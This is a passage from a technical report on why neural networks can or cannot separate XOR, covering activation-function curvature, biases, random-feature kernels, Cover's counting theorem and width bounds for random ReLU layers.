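| tanh | 0 | −1.29 | −0.23 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | −0.24 | −0.18 |

The sign of Δ doesn't matter, because a readout can reverse the sign of its weight. The sizes of Δ are only roughly comparable between rows, since the square also produces larger outputs than the sigmoid.

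For the square, the contrast Δ is 8w₁w₂ at every bias. For cosine, it is −4 cos(b) sin(w₁) sin(w₂), which is zero at a bias of π/2 and whenever either weight is a multiple of π. For GELU and SiLU, Δ changes sign between b = 1 and b = 3, so each has a bias in that range at which this unit has no contrast. Softplus has no such bias because it is strictly convex. Its even part around any b grows with |z|, so Δ always has the sign of w₁w₂.

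### Odd activation functions without biases

The zeros in the first column occur because tanh, sine and erf (an S-shaped curve much like tanh) are odd functions. An odd function has no even part around 0, so without a bias, Δ is zero for every choice of weights. Extra units only add more zeros to the layer's contrast vector. Extra layers don't help either, because an odd function of an odd function is odd.

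XOR is even, meaning that reversing the signs of both inputs leaves the output unchanged. A bias-free tanh layer sends opposite corners to opposite points, so the false pair and the true pair again share a midpoint, this time the origin.

The sigmoid is not an odd function, but it has the same defect because it equals 1/2 + tanh(z/2)/2, and the constant 1/2 cancels in the contrast. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, observed this defect in infinitely wide erf networks with random weights. Without biases, the networks' random functions had no component of even degree, where the degree is the number of inputs multiplied together, so they had no XOR component, which has degree 2.

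Adding a bias to each unit removes the obstruction, and two tanh units are then enough to separate XOR. Each unit's output increases with x₁ + x₂, but the difference tanh(x₁ + x₂ + 1) − tanh(x₁ + x₂ − 1) peaks where x₁ + x₂ = 0. It is 1.52 at the corners where XOR is true and 0.23 at the others.

Switching to 0/1 inputs also works, because this coding adds an implicit bias. A bias-free unit with weights w₁ and w₂ on 0/1 inputs equals a unit on ±1 inputs with half those weights and a bias of (w₁ + w₂)/2. For tanh with weights (1, 1), the contrast becomes −0.56. Two bias-free tanh units with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) map the false corners to (0, 0) and (0.96, 1.00) and both true corners to (0.76, 0.96). The true corners' shared point lies off the segment between the other two, so XOR is linearly separable. Units with w₁ = −w₂ still have no contrast, since their implicit bias is zero.

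This reverses the earlier advice to centre the inputs. Centring increases the margin of a hand-made product feature, but it removes the only source of contrast in a bias-free tanh layer. ReLU has the opposite problem. On 0/1 inputs without a bias, its contrast is max(0, w₁ + w₂) − max(0, w₁) − max(0, w₂), which is zero whenever the two weights have the same sign. The safe choice for either function is to include biases that are not fixed at zero. The report later compares tanh and ReLU networks with trained biases.

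### Curvature and the size of the weights

For a smooth activation function and small weights, a Taylor expansion around b gives σ(b + z) + σ(b − z) ≈ 2σ(b) + z²σ″(b). Subtracting the expansion at t from the one at s leaves (s² − t²)σ″(b), and s² − t² is 4w₁w₂, so

Δ ≈ 4w₁w₂σ″(b).

The contrast is therefore proportional to the curvature of the activation function at the bias. For a tanh unit with weights of 0.1 and a bias of 1, the rule predicts −0.0256, and the exact value is −0.0255.

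The rule also implies that the bias should go where the activation is most curved. For tanh, this is at about ±0.66, and there is no curvature at 0. GELU and SiLU are most curved at 0, where their second derivatives are 0.80 and 0.50. The second derivative changes sign at about ±1.41 for GELU and ±2.40 for SiLU, which explains the change of sign in the table.

Shrinking the weights affects ReLU and smooth units differently. With zero bias, halving a ReLU unit's weights halves its output at every corner, so only the scale of the images changes. In a smooth unit, the contrast shrinks with the square of the weights, while the differences between corners of the same class shrink only in proportion to the weights. With weights (ε, ε) and no bias, the outputs at the two false corners differ by 2ε for ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The contrast, as a fraction of that difference, is as follows:

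| ε | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

A smooth layer with small weights is thus nearly affine. The readout may still be able to compute XOR from it in exact arithmetic, but it needs very large weights, which amplify any noise in the hidden units.

ReLU loses its advantage when the bias is fixed at a nonzero value. With b = 0.5, weights of (1, 1) give a contrast of 1.5, weights of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5, and weights of (0.25, 0.25) give 0, because the kink now lies at the edge of the data. A smooth unit never loses its contrast this abruptly, provided that σ″(b) is not zero. Scaling down a ReLU layer therefore works best when the biases are scaled along with the weights.

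Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, also use derivatives to say when a smooth, non-decreasing activation function can change linear separability. They consider two points of opposite classes and a bias-free hidden layer. If x and y are the weighted inputs that a unit receives from the two points, they define

F(x, y) = [σ″(x) − σ″(y)](x − y) / [σ′(x) + σ′(y)].

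They prove that if F is greater than 2 at every hidden unit, the activation function reverses which of the two points scores higher along a given direction. They plot F for the sigmoid, tanh and two similar functions, and conclude that many activation functions can meet the condition.

The theorem is false as stated. For a single tanh unit with x = 3 and y = 1, F is about 2.9, but tanh(3) is greater than tanh(1) because tanh is increasing. The proof replaces an exact Taylor expansion with an approximate one. This approximation keeps a correction of third order in x − y but drops terms of the same order, so it can't determine the sign.

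XOR gives a second reason not to rely on the condition. In a bias-free tanh unit with weights (2, 1), the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce weighted inputs of 3 and 1. This pair satisfies F > 2, yet no layer of such units can compute XOR. The condition is too weak here because it applies to one pair of points, while the difficulty of XOR comes from all four.

### Random weights and kernels

Many networks start from random weights, and some leave the hidden layer untrained, so it is useful to average the contrast over the weights. The coefficient of x₁x₂ in a unit's output is Δ for 0/1 inputs and Δ/4 for ±1 inputs. For ±1 inputs, the average square of this coefficient over random weights, E[Δ²]/16, measures the strength of a random unit's XOR component.

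For ReLU without biases and with independent standard Gaussian weights, s and t are independent normal variables with variance 2. Each has a mean square of 2 and a mean absolute value of 2/√π. Since Δ = |s| − |t|,

E[Δ²] = 2 + 2 − 2(2/√π)² = 4 − 8/π ≈ 1.45,

and the strength is 1.45/16, or about 0.091. The average squared output of the same unit is 1, so XOR accounts for about 9% of it. The same calculation for other functions gives these shares.

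| Random units (±1 inputs, standard Gaussian weights) | Constant | x₁ and x₂ together | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Square, no bias | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Cosine, no bias | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| tanh or erf, no bias | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| erf, standard Gaussian bias | 32% | 64% | 4% |

A random bias is enough to give erf an XOR component, though a weak one.

These shares are a small case of a general theory. The kernel of a random layer, K(x, x′), is the average product of a unit's outputs at two inputs. For ±1 inputs and bias-free units, it depends only on c, the cosine of the angle between x and x′. Yang and Salman prove that the products of inputs are the eigenfunctions of every such kernel, and they give a formula for the eigenvalues. With two inputs, the formula for the product x₁x₂ reduces to

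¼[K(1) − 2K(0) + K(−1)].

For ReLU with standard Gaussian weights, K(1) = 1, K(0) = 1/π and K(−1) = 0, which again gives an eigenvalue of 0.091. If every output of a random layer is divided by the square root of the width, then as the width grows, the contrast vector becomes perpendicular to both within-class differences and the margin approaches the square root of the eigenvalue, about 0.30.

Yang and Salman treat an eigenfunction's share as a rough guide to how easily a network learns it. When they trained ReLU networks to fit polynomials of various degrees in 128 inputs, a larger share generally went with a lower validation loss, but the relation was loose and changed with the degree. They also prove that eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. This doesn't rank XOR below the single inputs, because XOR has degree 2 and a single input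 has degree 1. For example, a cosine layer without biases has an XOR component but no linear component.

The kernel above describes a network in which only the readout is trained. The neural tangent kernel describes very wide networks in which all the weights change slightly during training. *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Simon, Anand and DeWeese, 2021) gives its formula for ReLU, and putting that formula into the eigenvalue expression raises XOR's share from 9% to 17%. This agrees with Yang and Salman's finding that training every layer tends to favour functions of higher degree.

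Simon and colleagues also start from a desired kernel and derive an activation function that produces it. They write the kernel as K(c) = a₀ + a₁c + a₂c² + …, with no negative coefficients, and expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. A single hidden layer without biases has exactly this kernel if the k-th Hermite coefficient is √aₖ, with either sign. For the neural tangent kernel, the coefficient is √(aₖ/(k + 1)).

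Applied to XOR, the theorem shows which activation function is best for random features. Putting the series into the eigenvalue expression gives

½(a₂ + a₄ + a₆ + …).

The odd Hermite terms and the constant term contribute nothing to XOR's share, which is at most one half. The share reaches that limit when the activation function has only even Hermite terms of degree 2 or more. The simplest such function is z² − 1, with weights scaled so that z has variance 1. The other half of this function's output is a constant for each unit, which the readout can subtract.

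Simon and colleagues conclude that biases are unimportant if the activation function is chosen well. This condition matters for XOR, because it rules out every odd function.

The paper tests the method on the parity of 11 inputs, training on half of the 2,048 possible patterns and testing on the rest. ReLU networks with four hidden layers classified only 29% of the test patterns correctly, well below chance. Flipping any one input changes the parity, whereas ReLU kernels tend to give nearby patterns the same label. Networks with one hidden layer and the activation function ½ sin(6z) reached 100% in every run. With 10 sin(6z), which has the same kernel up to scale, the average was 82%. The kernel therefore can't explain the perfect score, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

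An odd activation function suits 11 inputs because the parity of an odd number of ±1 inputs is an odd function. Simon and colleagues suggest that sine may have succeeded because parity can be written as sin(π/2 · Σxᵢ), which holds for 11 inputs up to a sign. With two inputs, the same expression is 0 at all four corners, so XOR needs cosine, or a sine with a bias of π/2.

### Multiplication from four units

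The formula for Δ is symmetric in weights and inputs, because a unit with weights (x₁, x₂) and inputs (1, 1) receives the same sum as a unit with weights (1, 1) and inputs (x₁, x₂). A layer can therefore use the formula to approximate the product of its inputs. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) uses this to build a multiplication gate from four hidden units with a shared bias b and weights λ(1, 1), λ(−1, −1), λ(1, −1) and λ(−1, 1). The readout adds the first two outputs, subtracts the other two and divides by 4λ²σ″(b). The result is x₁x₂ with a relative error of order λ²(x₁² + x₂²), which goes to zero as λ does.

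Any smooth nonlinear activation function σ will work, because σ″(b) ≠ 0 for some bias b. With SiLU and no bias, the gate outputs 0.76 at (1, 1) if λ = 1 and 0.997 if λ = 0.1. The smaller λ is more accurate, but it increases the readout weights from 0.5 to 50, so an error of 0.01 in a single hidden unit moves the output by 0.5. XOR only requires the right sign at four points, so λ = 1 is the better choice.

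Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying n numbers in one hidden layer takes 2ⁿ units for a generic smooth activation function, while a deep network needs only about 4n. For n = 2, the minimum of four can hold only if the readout has no constant. With one, three units are enough, because

σ(b + λx₁ + λx₂) − σ(b + λx₁) − σ(b + λx₂) + σ(b)

is also close to λ²σ″(b)x₁x₂, and σ(b) is a constant. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same idea in its multiplication gate, which approximates three squares and combines them as ½[(u + v)² − u² − v²].

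For 0/1 inputs, the product is AND, and Lin and colleagues need only one unit to approximate it, a steep sigmoid of β(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) that approaches AND as β grows. Ten correct decimal places need β ≈ 46, rather than the β ≈ 23 they estimate, because the sigmoid's input is only β/2 away from zero at the corners nearest the threshold. At β = 23, the error is about 0.00001.

If the activation function is the square, two units compute the product x₁x₂ exactly, since (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂. But success on XOR doesn't make the square a good general choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states the standard theorem that one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if its activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. The square is a polynomial, and a layer of squares, however wide, contains products of at most two inputs, so it can't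 produce the parity of three ±1 inputs. Conversely, tanh satisfies the theorem's condition but fails on XOR without biases, which the theorem assumes are available.

### Activation functions that compute XOR in one unit

A single unit can compute XOR if its activation function is not monotone, as shown earlier with the square and the absolute value. With cosine, the unit cos(π(x₁ + x₂)/2) outputs −1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and +1 at the other two corners, which is exactly XOR in the ±1 coding.

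GELU and SiLU can do it too, although they look much like ReLU. Both dip below zero for moderately negative inputs and return towards zero for very negative ones. SiLU's lowest value is −0.28, at z ≈ −1.28. A SiLU unit with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1.28 puts both true corners at this minimum, while the false corners give −0.12 and 0.49. A threshold at −0.2 then separates the classes with a margin of about 0.08. Larger weights push the −0.12 towards 0, but the margin can't exceed 0.14, half the depth of the dip. GELU's dip is shallower, which limits its margin to about 0.085, and a network can hardly rely on margins this small.

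Another approach is to give the activation function two arguments. Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021), in *Logical Activation Functions*, treat the value that enters a unit as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that some feature is present. From two independent log-odds x and y, they derive the log-odds that both features are present or both absent, which is XNOR, the negation of XOR. The exact expression needs exponentials and logarithms, so they replace it with a cheap approximation:

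sgn(xy) · min(|x|, |y|).

This is half of |x + y| − |x − y|, so one such unit can replace the four-ReLU layer built earlier. At the ±1 corners, the approximation gives ±1, while the exact log-odds are ±0.43. The signs agree, but the approximation is overconfident when both inputs are weak.

Lowe and colleagues tested the XNOR function on the parity of four inputs, using a network with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units. The network learned sparse weights and classified every input correctly. With ReLU, the same network reached 60% accuracy, and making it wider or deeper improved accuracy without producing sparse weights. The comparison favours XNOR by design, because parity can be computed by applying XNOR repeatedly. It shows that training can find the short solution when the activation function already computes the operation the task needs, but it is little evidence about other tasks.

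Some biological neurons may also have a non-monotone response. In 2020, Gidon and colleagues described a new kind of electrical pulse in the dendrites (input branches) of human cortical neurons. The tissue came from operations on patients with epilepsy or tumours, according to the review *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials*. Another review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, reports that the pulses were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and shrank with stronger stimuli. In a detailed computer model of the cell, a dendrite with this response fired for either of two inputs alone but not for both together.

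The recordings established the shape of the response, and the XOR result came from the simulation. Li, Sun and Zang (2026) reproduce the model's equation in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*. In this equation, the pulse is absent below −36 millivolts, and above that threshold its amplitude falls by a factor of e for every 11.7 millivolts. The response rises steeply and then decays, much like the hump that two shifted tanh units produce.

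Li and colleagues simulated the same type of cell under more realistic input, with synapses firing at random times. Either of two input pathways alone made the cell fire, but both together held its membrane at a voltage too high for it to keep firing. The full XOR pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of 20 runs in every condition they repeated. It failed completely when all the synapses fired at the same moment, because the voltage then fell too soon to block firing. Li and colleagues say only experiments on real neurons can show whether the full response occurs under natural input.

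### Beyond the four corners

Activation functions that give the same results at the corners can give different results elsewhere. With λ = 1 and without the final division, the four-unit layer's total at (x₁, x₂) is σ(b + x₁ + x₂) + σ(b − x₁ − x₂) − σ(b + x₁ − x₂) − σ(b − x₁ + x₂). All three points in the table have two positive inputs, so a rule based on the signs of the inputs would put them in the same class.

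| Activation function | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (10, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, b = 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| GELU, b = 0 | 1.91 | 2.01 | 10.00 |
| SiLU, b = 0 | 1.52 | 2.22 | 10.07 |
| Square, b = 0 | 8 | 32 | 400 |
| tanh, b = 1 | −1.29 | −0.03 | −0.0007 |
| Cosine, b = 0 | −2.83 | 2.55 | −2.09 |

In every row but the last, the sign stays the same, because |x₁ + x₂| is larger than |x₁ − x₂| exactly when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. So if the even part of the activation function only rises, or only falls, as |z| grows, the layer divides the whole plane into the correct quadrants.

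The size of the total depends on the activation function. With ReLU, it is twice the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, so one extreme input can't inflate it. With GELU and SiLU, the total behaves like a product of the inputs near the origin and like ReLU's total far from it. With the square, it behaves like a product everywhere, so a single outlier can dominate a readout that combines many units. tanh saturates, so at (10, 5) its total still has the correct sign, but a tiny amount of noise would reverse it. Cosine's total is −4 sin(x₁) sin(x₂), whose sign alternates in a checkerboard pattern and is reliable only while both inputs stay between −π and π.

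A single unit can't produce quadrants with any activation function of one variable, because its output depends only on w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so divides the plane into parallel stripes. With weights (1, 1), the square and the absolute value predict "true" in a single diagonal band, like the two-ReLU map. The SiLU unit above also has one band, where x₁ + x₂ is between about −1.12 and 0.73. The cosine unit's stripes repeat across the whole plane, so it gives opposite answers at (1, 1) and (2, 2). Lowe and colleagues' XNOR function can produce quadrants because it receives the two inputs separately.

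The simulated neuron behaves like a single unit with one band. Its response depends on the total drive, so one strong pathway can silence the cell just as two moderate ones do. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, the cell stayed active when 140 synapses fired 10 times a second but was blocked when they fired 40 times a second. The cell computes XOR only while each pathway's strength stays within a limited range.

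## Choosing the width for the geometry of the data

The activation function and the biases determine whether a hidden unit can have any contrast. The number of units a layer needs depends on where the data lie. A handful of random units makes the four corners separable. Regions around the corners need more units, and for some unbounded regions no single ReLU layer is wide enough.

### Random units on the four corners

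With ±1 inputs, a bias-free ReLU unit with standard Gaussian weights w₁ and w₂ outputs |s| at one false corner, |t| at one true corner, and 0 at the other two, where s = w₁ + w₂ and t = w₁ − w₂ as before. The two corners where it is active are neighbours, so each unit is active along one side of the square.

Suppose one unit is active at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a second unit, with sums s′ and t′, is active at the opposite corners, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The false corners then map to (|s|, 0) and (0, |s′|), and the true corners to (|t|, 0) and (0, |t′|). The segments joining each pair cross unless the false corner is farther from the origin than the true corner on both axes, or closer on both. Since |s| is larger than |t| exactly when w₁w₂ is positive, the two units make XOR linearly separable exactly when w₁w₂ has the same sign in both.

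For example, units with weights (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) send the false corners to (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) and the true corners to (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The readout h₁ + h₂ − 1 separates them with a margin of 0.35. Changing the second unit's weights to (−1, 0.5) swaps its two nonzero outputs. The segment joining the false corners then crosses the segment joining the true corners at (0.375, 0.375), even though both units still have a contrast of size 1.

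Two random units make XOR linearly separable about 20% of the time. In a quarter of cases, the units are active on opposite sides of the square, and half of those pairs succeed. In another quarter, they are active on the same side, and the pair fails because one corner of each class maps to the origin. In the remaining half, they are active on sides that share a corner, and about 15% of those pairs succeed.

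A third unit makes the classes much more likely to be linearly separable. For the segments to meet, the point a fraction p of the way along one must equal the point a fraction q of the way along the other, and each unit gives one equation in p and q. Three random equations in two unknowns almost never have a common solution, except when all the units are active on the same side, so that two corners of opposite classes both map to the origin. With D ≥ 3 units, this happens with probability 4 × (1/4)ᴰ.

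| Random bias-free ReLU units | Chance that XOR is readable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 93.8% |
| 4 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

These are the chances that some separating readout exists, however small its margin. Extra units also make a large margin more likely. We can't infer from these chances whether gradient descent would find suitable units in a layer of the same width.

### Cover's counting theorem

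The jump at three units reflects a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. It concerns N points in D dimensions that are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie on a plane, and so on, up to D + 1 points on a hyperplane. A linear readout can then produce exactly

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the formula for hyperplanes through the origin, which has one term fewer. A readout's constant, treated as one more weight, supplies the extra term. The geometry is older than the application: Cover and Efron credit Jakob Steiner with proving the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

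*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the proof, which adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the old points under a given labelling can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the new point on either side, so that labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is the count for the old points in D − 1 dimensions. Three points in the plane have 8 separable labellings. When a fourth point is added, 6 of these yield two labellings each and the other 2 yield one each, which gives the 14 found earlier for the square.

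Two consequences matter for width:

- If N ≤ D + 1, every labelling is separable. A layer of N − 1 units is therefore enough for N points whose images are in general position, whatever their labels.
- If N = 2(D + 1), exactly half of the labellings are separable. Beyond that, the proportion falls towards zero as points are added.

For the four corners, N − 1 is 3, the width at which random units became reliable.

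With only two units, the theorem gives 14 separable labellings out of 16 for any four images in general position, but it doesn't specify which 14. For the successful pair above, with weights (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the two inseparable labellings are x₂ and its negation instead of XOR and its negation, so a linear readout of the layer can compute XOR but can no longer recover the input x₂.

Cover's count also depends on the points being in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that if the points lie in a subspace, the count uses the dimension of the subspace, which is why a thousand affine features of the square still allow only 14 labellings. In other cases, according to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), the exact number is harder to find but is always lower than Cover's. For example, Cover's formula gives 3,882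 labellings for 16 points in general position in four dimensions, but the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube allow only 1,882 because many of them share a plane.

A feature map that makes fewer labellings separable can still work if the required labelling is among them. The textbook two-ReLU map merges the true corners, which leaves three distinct points and only 8 separable labellings, but XOR is one of them. Cover's theorem therefore suits a layer that must handle arbitrary labels. A known function can need far fewer units if they are well chosen. The parity of ten inputs has 1,024 corners, so the general guarantee requires 1,023 units, while the alternating sum of ReLUs described earlier needs ten.

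### Gaussian width

Real inputs rarely sit exactly on four corners. If noise spreads each corner into a disc, the layer has to separate infinitely many points, and Cover's theorem no longer gives a finite width. The width needed then depends on how large the discs are and how far apart they lie.

Theorems about random layers usually measure size by Gaussian width. Draw a random vector g with independent standard Gaussian entries, find the largest value that g·x takes over the set, and average that value over many draws. In symbols,

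w(X) = E[sup g·x], with the supremum over all x in X.

The width of a set is roughly how far it extends in a random direction. A single point has width 0, because g·x averages out to zero. The two false corners of the ±1 square have width 1.13, and all four corners together have width 1.60. Filling in the square doesn't change the width, because the largest value of g·x always occurs at a corner.

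In high dimensions, Gaussian width differs sharply from diameter. A ball of radius ρ in d dimensions has a width of about ρ√d, which grows with d, while its diameter stays at 2ρ. A flat disc of the same radius that spans only r of those dimensions has a width of about ρ√r. A set of N points in the unit ball has a width of at most about √(2 log N). Gaussian width therefore distinguishes data that vary in many directions from data that only have many coordinates.

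### Random ReLU layers on bounded regions

Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* that, for any two bounded classes at least a distance δ apart, two random ReLU layers make the classes linearly separable with high probability if the layers are wide enough. The weights are Gaussian and the biases are uniform on an interval from −λ to λ.

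Each unit in the first layer corresponds to a random line, or hyperplane, through the input space. With enough units, several hyperplanes lie between every pair of small patches from opposite classes, and their units are off at the centre of the negative patch and on at the centre of the positive one. After this layer, each negative patch can be separated from the whole positive class by its own hyperplane. Dirksen and colleagues compare the positive class to a planet and the negative patches to satellites around it. In the second layer, some random units are on throughout one negative patch and off over the entire positive class. Adding up such units, with at least a few for each negative patch, gives a readout that is positive on the negative class and zero on the positive class. A constant then sets the threshold.

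This argument requires biases. Without a bias, a unit's hyperplane passes through the origin, so the unit cannot be off at (1, 1) and on at (3, 3). This problem does not arise for the XOR corners because no two of them lie in the same direction from the origin.

The first layer's width grows with the square of the classes' Gaussian widths. The second layer needs more units, because a random hyperplane rarely separates two whole sets. Dirksen and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of separation shrinks exponentially with the squared Gaussian width, so their bound on the second layer's width grows exponentially. If the classes are made of balls of radius ρ, the exponent contains ρ²d, so ρ has to shrink like 1/√d to keep the width manageable. For finite sets of points, Dirksen and colleagues expect their bound can be improved, since other methods memorise N labels with N units, up to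 logarithmic factors.

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022) proved in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* that one wide random layer is enough to make two classes linearly separable. For finite sets, they order the points by distance from the origin. A wide random layer contains, for each point, a unit that is on at that point and off at every point of the opposite class that is no further out. They then set the readout weights for these units from the innermost point outwards. Each new weight only has to be large enough to outweigh the ones already set, because the units whose weights are set later are either off at this point or push its output towards the correct class.

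The price is a width that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions d. In the version with weight vectors of length 1, the sufficient width is

n ≥ log(N/η)/p, where p = (1/(8(d − 1))) × (δ²/(8R²))ᵈ.

Here R is the distance from the origin to the furthest point, η is the allowed chance of failure, and the biases are drawn uniformly between −R and R. For the four corners, R = √2, δ = 2 and p = 1/128, so 561 units guarantee at least a 95% chance of success. The guaranteed margin is only about 0.00002, because the readout weights in the proof can grow by a large factor at every step.

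With Gaussian weights, the theorem requires biases that range from −6 to 6, and the sufficient width rises to about 23,800. Part of the increase is real waste, because only about 27% of the units then have a bias small enough to give them any contrast. But most of the gap between 23,800 and the three or four units in the table exists because the proof has to cover every arrangement of the points. For ten ±1 inputs, the version of the theorem with unit-length weights gives a sufficient width of about 7 × 10¹⁵ units.

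Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound that depends exponentially on the data's squared Gaussian width rather than on d. This helps when the data have many coordinates but vary in few directions. They describe the bound as escaping the curse of dimensionality, but this is true only for such data, because the squared Gaussian width of a full-dimensional ball is proportional to d.

### Subspaces and quadratic units

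Stronger assumptions about the data give much smaller widths. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, assume that each class lies in its own r-dimensional subspace, which is a flat set through the origin, and that the two subspaces meet only at the origin. The hidden units have Gaussian weights, no biases and the square as their activation function. Xu and colleagues prove that such a layer separates the classes, apart from the origin itself, with probability at least 1 − δ if its width is of order

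r³ log(r/δ) / sin²θ.

Here δ is the chance of failure and θ is the smallest principal angle, which measures how close the two subspaces come to each other. The number of input coordinates does not appear.

The ±1 XOR corners are the simplest case. The false corners lie on the line x₁ = x₂ and the true corners on the line x₁ = −x₂. The lines are one-dimensional and perpendicular, so r = 1 and θ = 90°. The explicit constant in the proof then gives a width of 20π log(2/δ), or 232 units for a 95% guarantee. The 0/1 corners do not fit the assumption, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on different lines through the origin, so the inputs must be centred first.

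A direct calculation again gives a much smaller number. A random square unit outputs s² at both false corners and t² at both true corners. These values differ with probability 1, so one unit is enough for the corners. The theorem covers the whole diagonals, including points very close to the origin, which forces the readout's constant to be zero. Two random units are then enough. They map one diagonal to a ray in the direction (s₁², s₂²) and the other to a ray in the direction (t₁², t₂²), where the subscripts number the units. A line through the origin separates these rays unless they point the same way. Bias-free ReLU units respond to the two halves of a diagonal separately, and the same task takes at least four of them, the number in the four-ReLU formula.

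Xu and colleagues compared ReLU and quadratic activations on synthetic subspaces in 128 dimensions. They drew 5,000 points from each subspace, passed them through a random layer and trained a linear classifier on the result. The subspace dimension ranged from 4 to 64 and the layer width from 32 to 1,024, both in powers of two. The width needed for perfect accuracy grew with the subspace dimension and was similar for both activations throughout. In a second comparison, which included other activation functions, every function reached perfect accuracy at large enough widths, but the square needed noticeably smaller ones. The two results are compatible because testing only powers of two can hide a difference of less than a factor of two. No one has yet proved that ReLU layers obey the same polynomial bound.

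Xu and colleagues also tried 10,000 raw images from each of two collections, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Linear classifiers reached near-perfect training accuracy with about 2,048 to 4,096 random features. They take this as support for their theory, since CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many coordinates but did not need a wider layer. However, the upper end of the range is weak evidence, because Cover's theorem implies that 4,999 features in general position are enough to separate half of all two-class labellings of 10,000 points, including meaningless ones.

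### Covering the classes with convex pieces

Liu and Yang (2026) show in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* that a finite ReLU network can separate two classes with a positive margin if and only if finitely many closed convex sets cover each class and every set covering one class is a positive distance from every set covering the other. When such covers exist, two hidden layers are enough.

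The construction is a logical formula in ReLU units. For each positive piece i and negative piece j, a first-layer unit zᵢⱼ is 0 on the positive piece and at least some value c on the negative piece. For each positive piece, a second-layer unit computes

qᵢ = max(0, c − zᵢ₁ − zᵢ₂ − …).

The second-layer unit qᵢ equals c on piece i, where all the first-layer units in its sum are off. It equals 0 on every negative piece, because at least one of those first-layer units subtracts c or more there. The sum of the qᵢ is therefore at least c on the positive class and 0 on the negative class. XOR with a disc around each corner has two pieces per class, so this construction uses four units in the first layer and two in the second.

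For the converse, Liu and Yang use the fact that a ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many convex regions. Within each region, the points where the output exceeds a positive threshold form a convex set, and so do the points where it lies below the matching negative threshold. These sets are the required pieces. The positive sets stay at least a fixed distance from the negative ones because the network's output changes at a limited rate.

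If the classes are bounded, a positive distance between them guarantees suitable covers, and one hidden layer can separate them. For unbounded classes, a positive distance may not be enough. The even and odd integers, for example, are 1 apart, but any convex set that contains two even integers also contains an odd one. Covering the even integers without including any odd ones would therefore take infinitely many convex sets, so no finite ReLU network can separate the two classes, although a single cosine unit, cos(πx), can.

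Liu and Yang also prove a theorem about random layers, under the further condition that no difference cone contains both a direction and its opposite. The difference cone of a positive and a negative piece consists of all directions from a point in the negative piece to a point in the positive piece, together with the limits of those directions. To separate the two pieces, a hyperplane's weight vector must have a non-negative dot product with every direction in the cone. If the cone contains both v and −v, the weight vector must be perpendicular to v, which a random vector has probability zero of being.

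Under this condition, two random ReLU layers separate the classes with high probability. The sufficient width for each layer is proportional to 1 + ω², where ω is the largest Gaussian width among the difference cones, each restricted to unit vectors. This improves on the exponential dependence in the two-layer theorem of Dirksen and colleagues. However, the constants can still grow exponentially with other features of the data, such as the number of pieces and their distance from the origin relative to the gap.

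The dependence on ω² is the best possible in general. Liu and Yang construct classes from opposite-facing cones and single points, for which each layer needs a width proportional to the dimension. In a narrower layer, a random weight matrix is likely to map two points of opposite classes to exactly the same features. No later layer can then separate those points, so widening other layers does not make up for a narrow one.

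### Four XOR regions in 1,024 dimensions

Liu and Yang tested the theory on XOR. They placed four flat cells in a space of 1,024 dimensions, with centres at (±1, ±½) in the first two coordinates and 0 in the rest. Cells at opposite corners shared a class. Each cell extended only in the remaining 1,022 dimensions, with a radius of 0.1 in one direction and a smaller, adjustable radius in the others. For each setting, they drew 200 pairs of random layers, fitted linear readouts and counted a trial as a success only if a calculation certified a positive margin over all of every cell. The thresholds below are the smallest tested widths that succeeded in at least 190 of the 200 trials.

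In the first experiment, the span dimension, meaning the number of dimensions that each difference cone occupies, stayed at 128 while the cells grew.

| ω² | First-layer threshold | Selected widths of both layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 8, 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16, 24 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 20, 40 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 24, 80 |
| 2.0 | 24 | 40, 112 |
| 2.5 | 24 | 56, 160 |
| 3.0 | 28 | 56, 256 |

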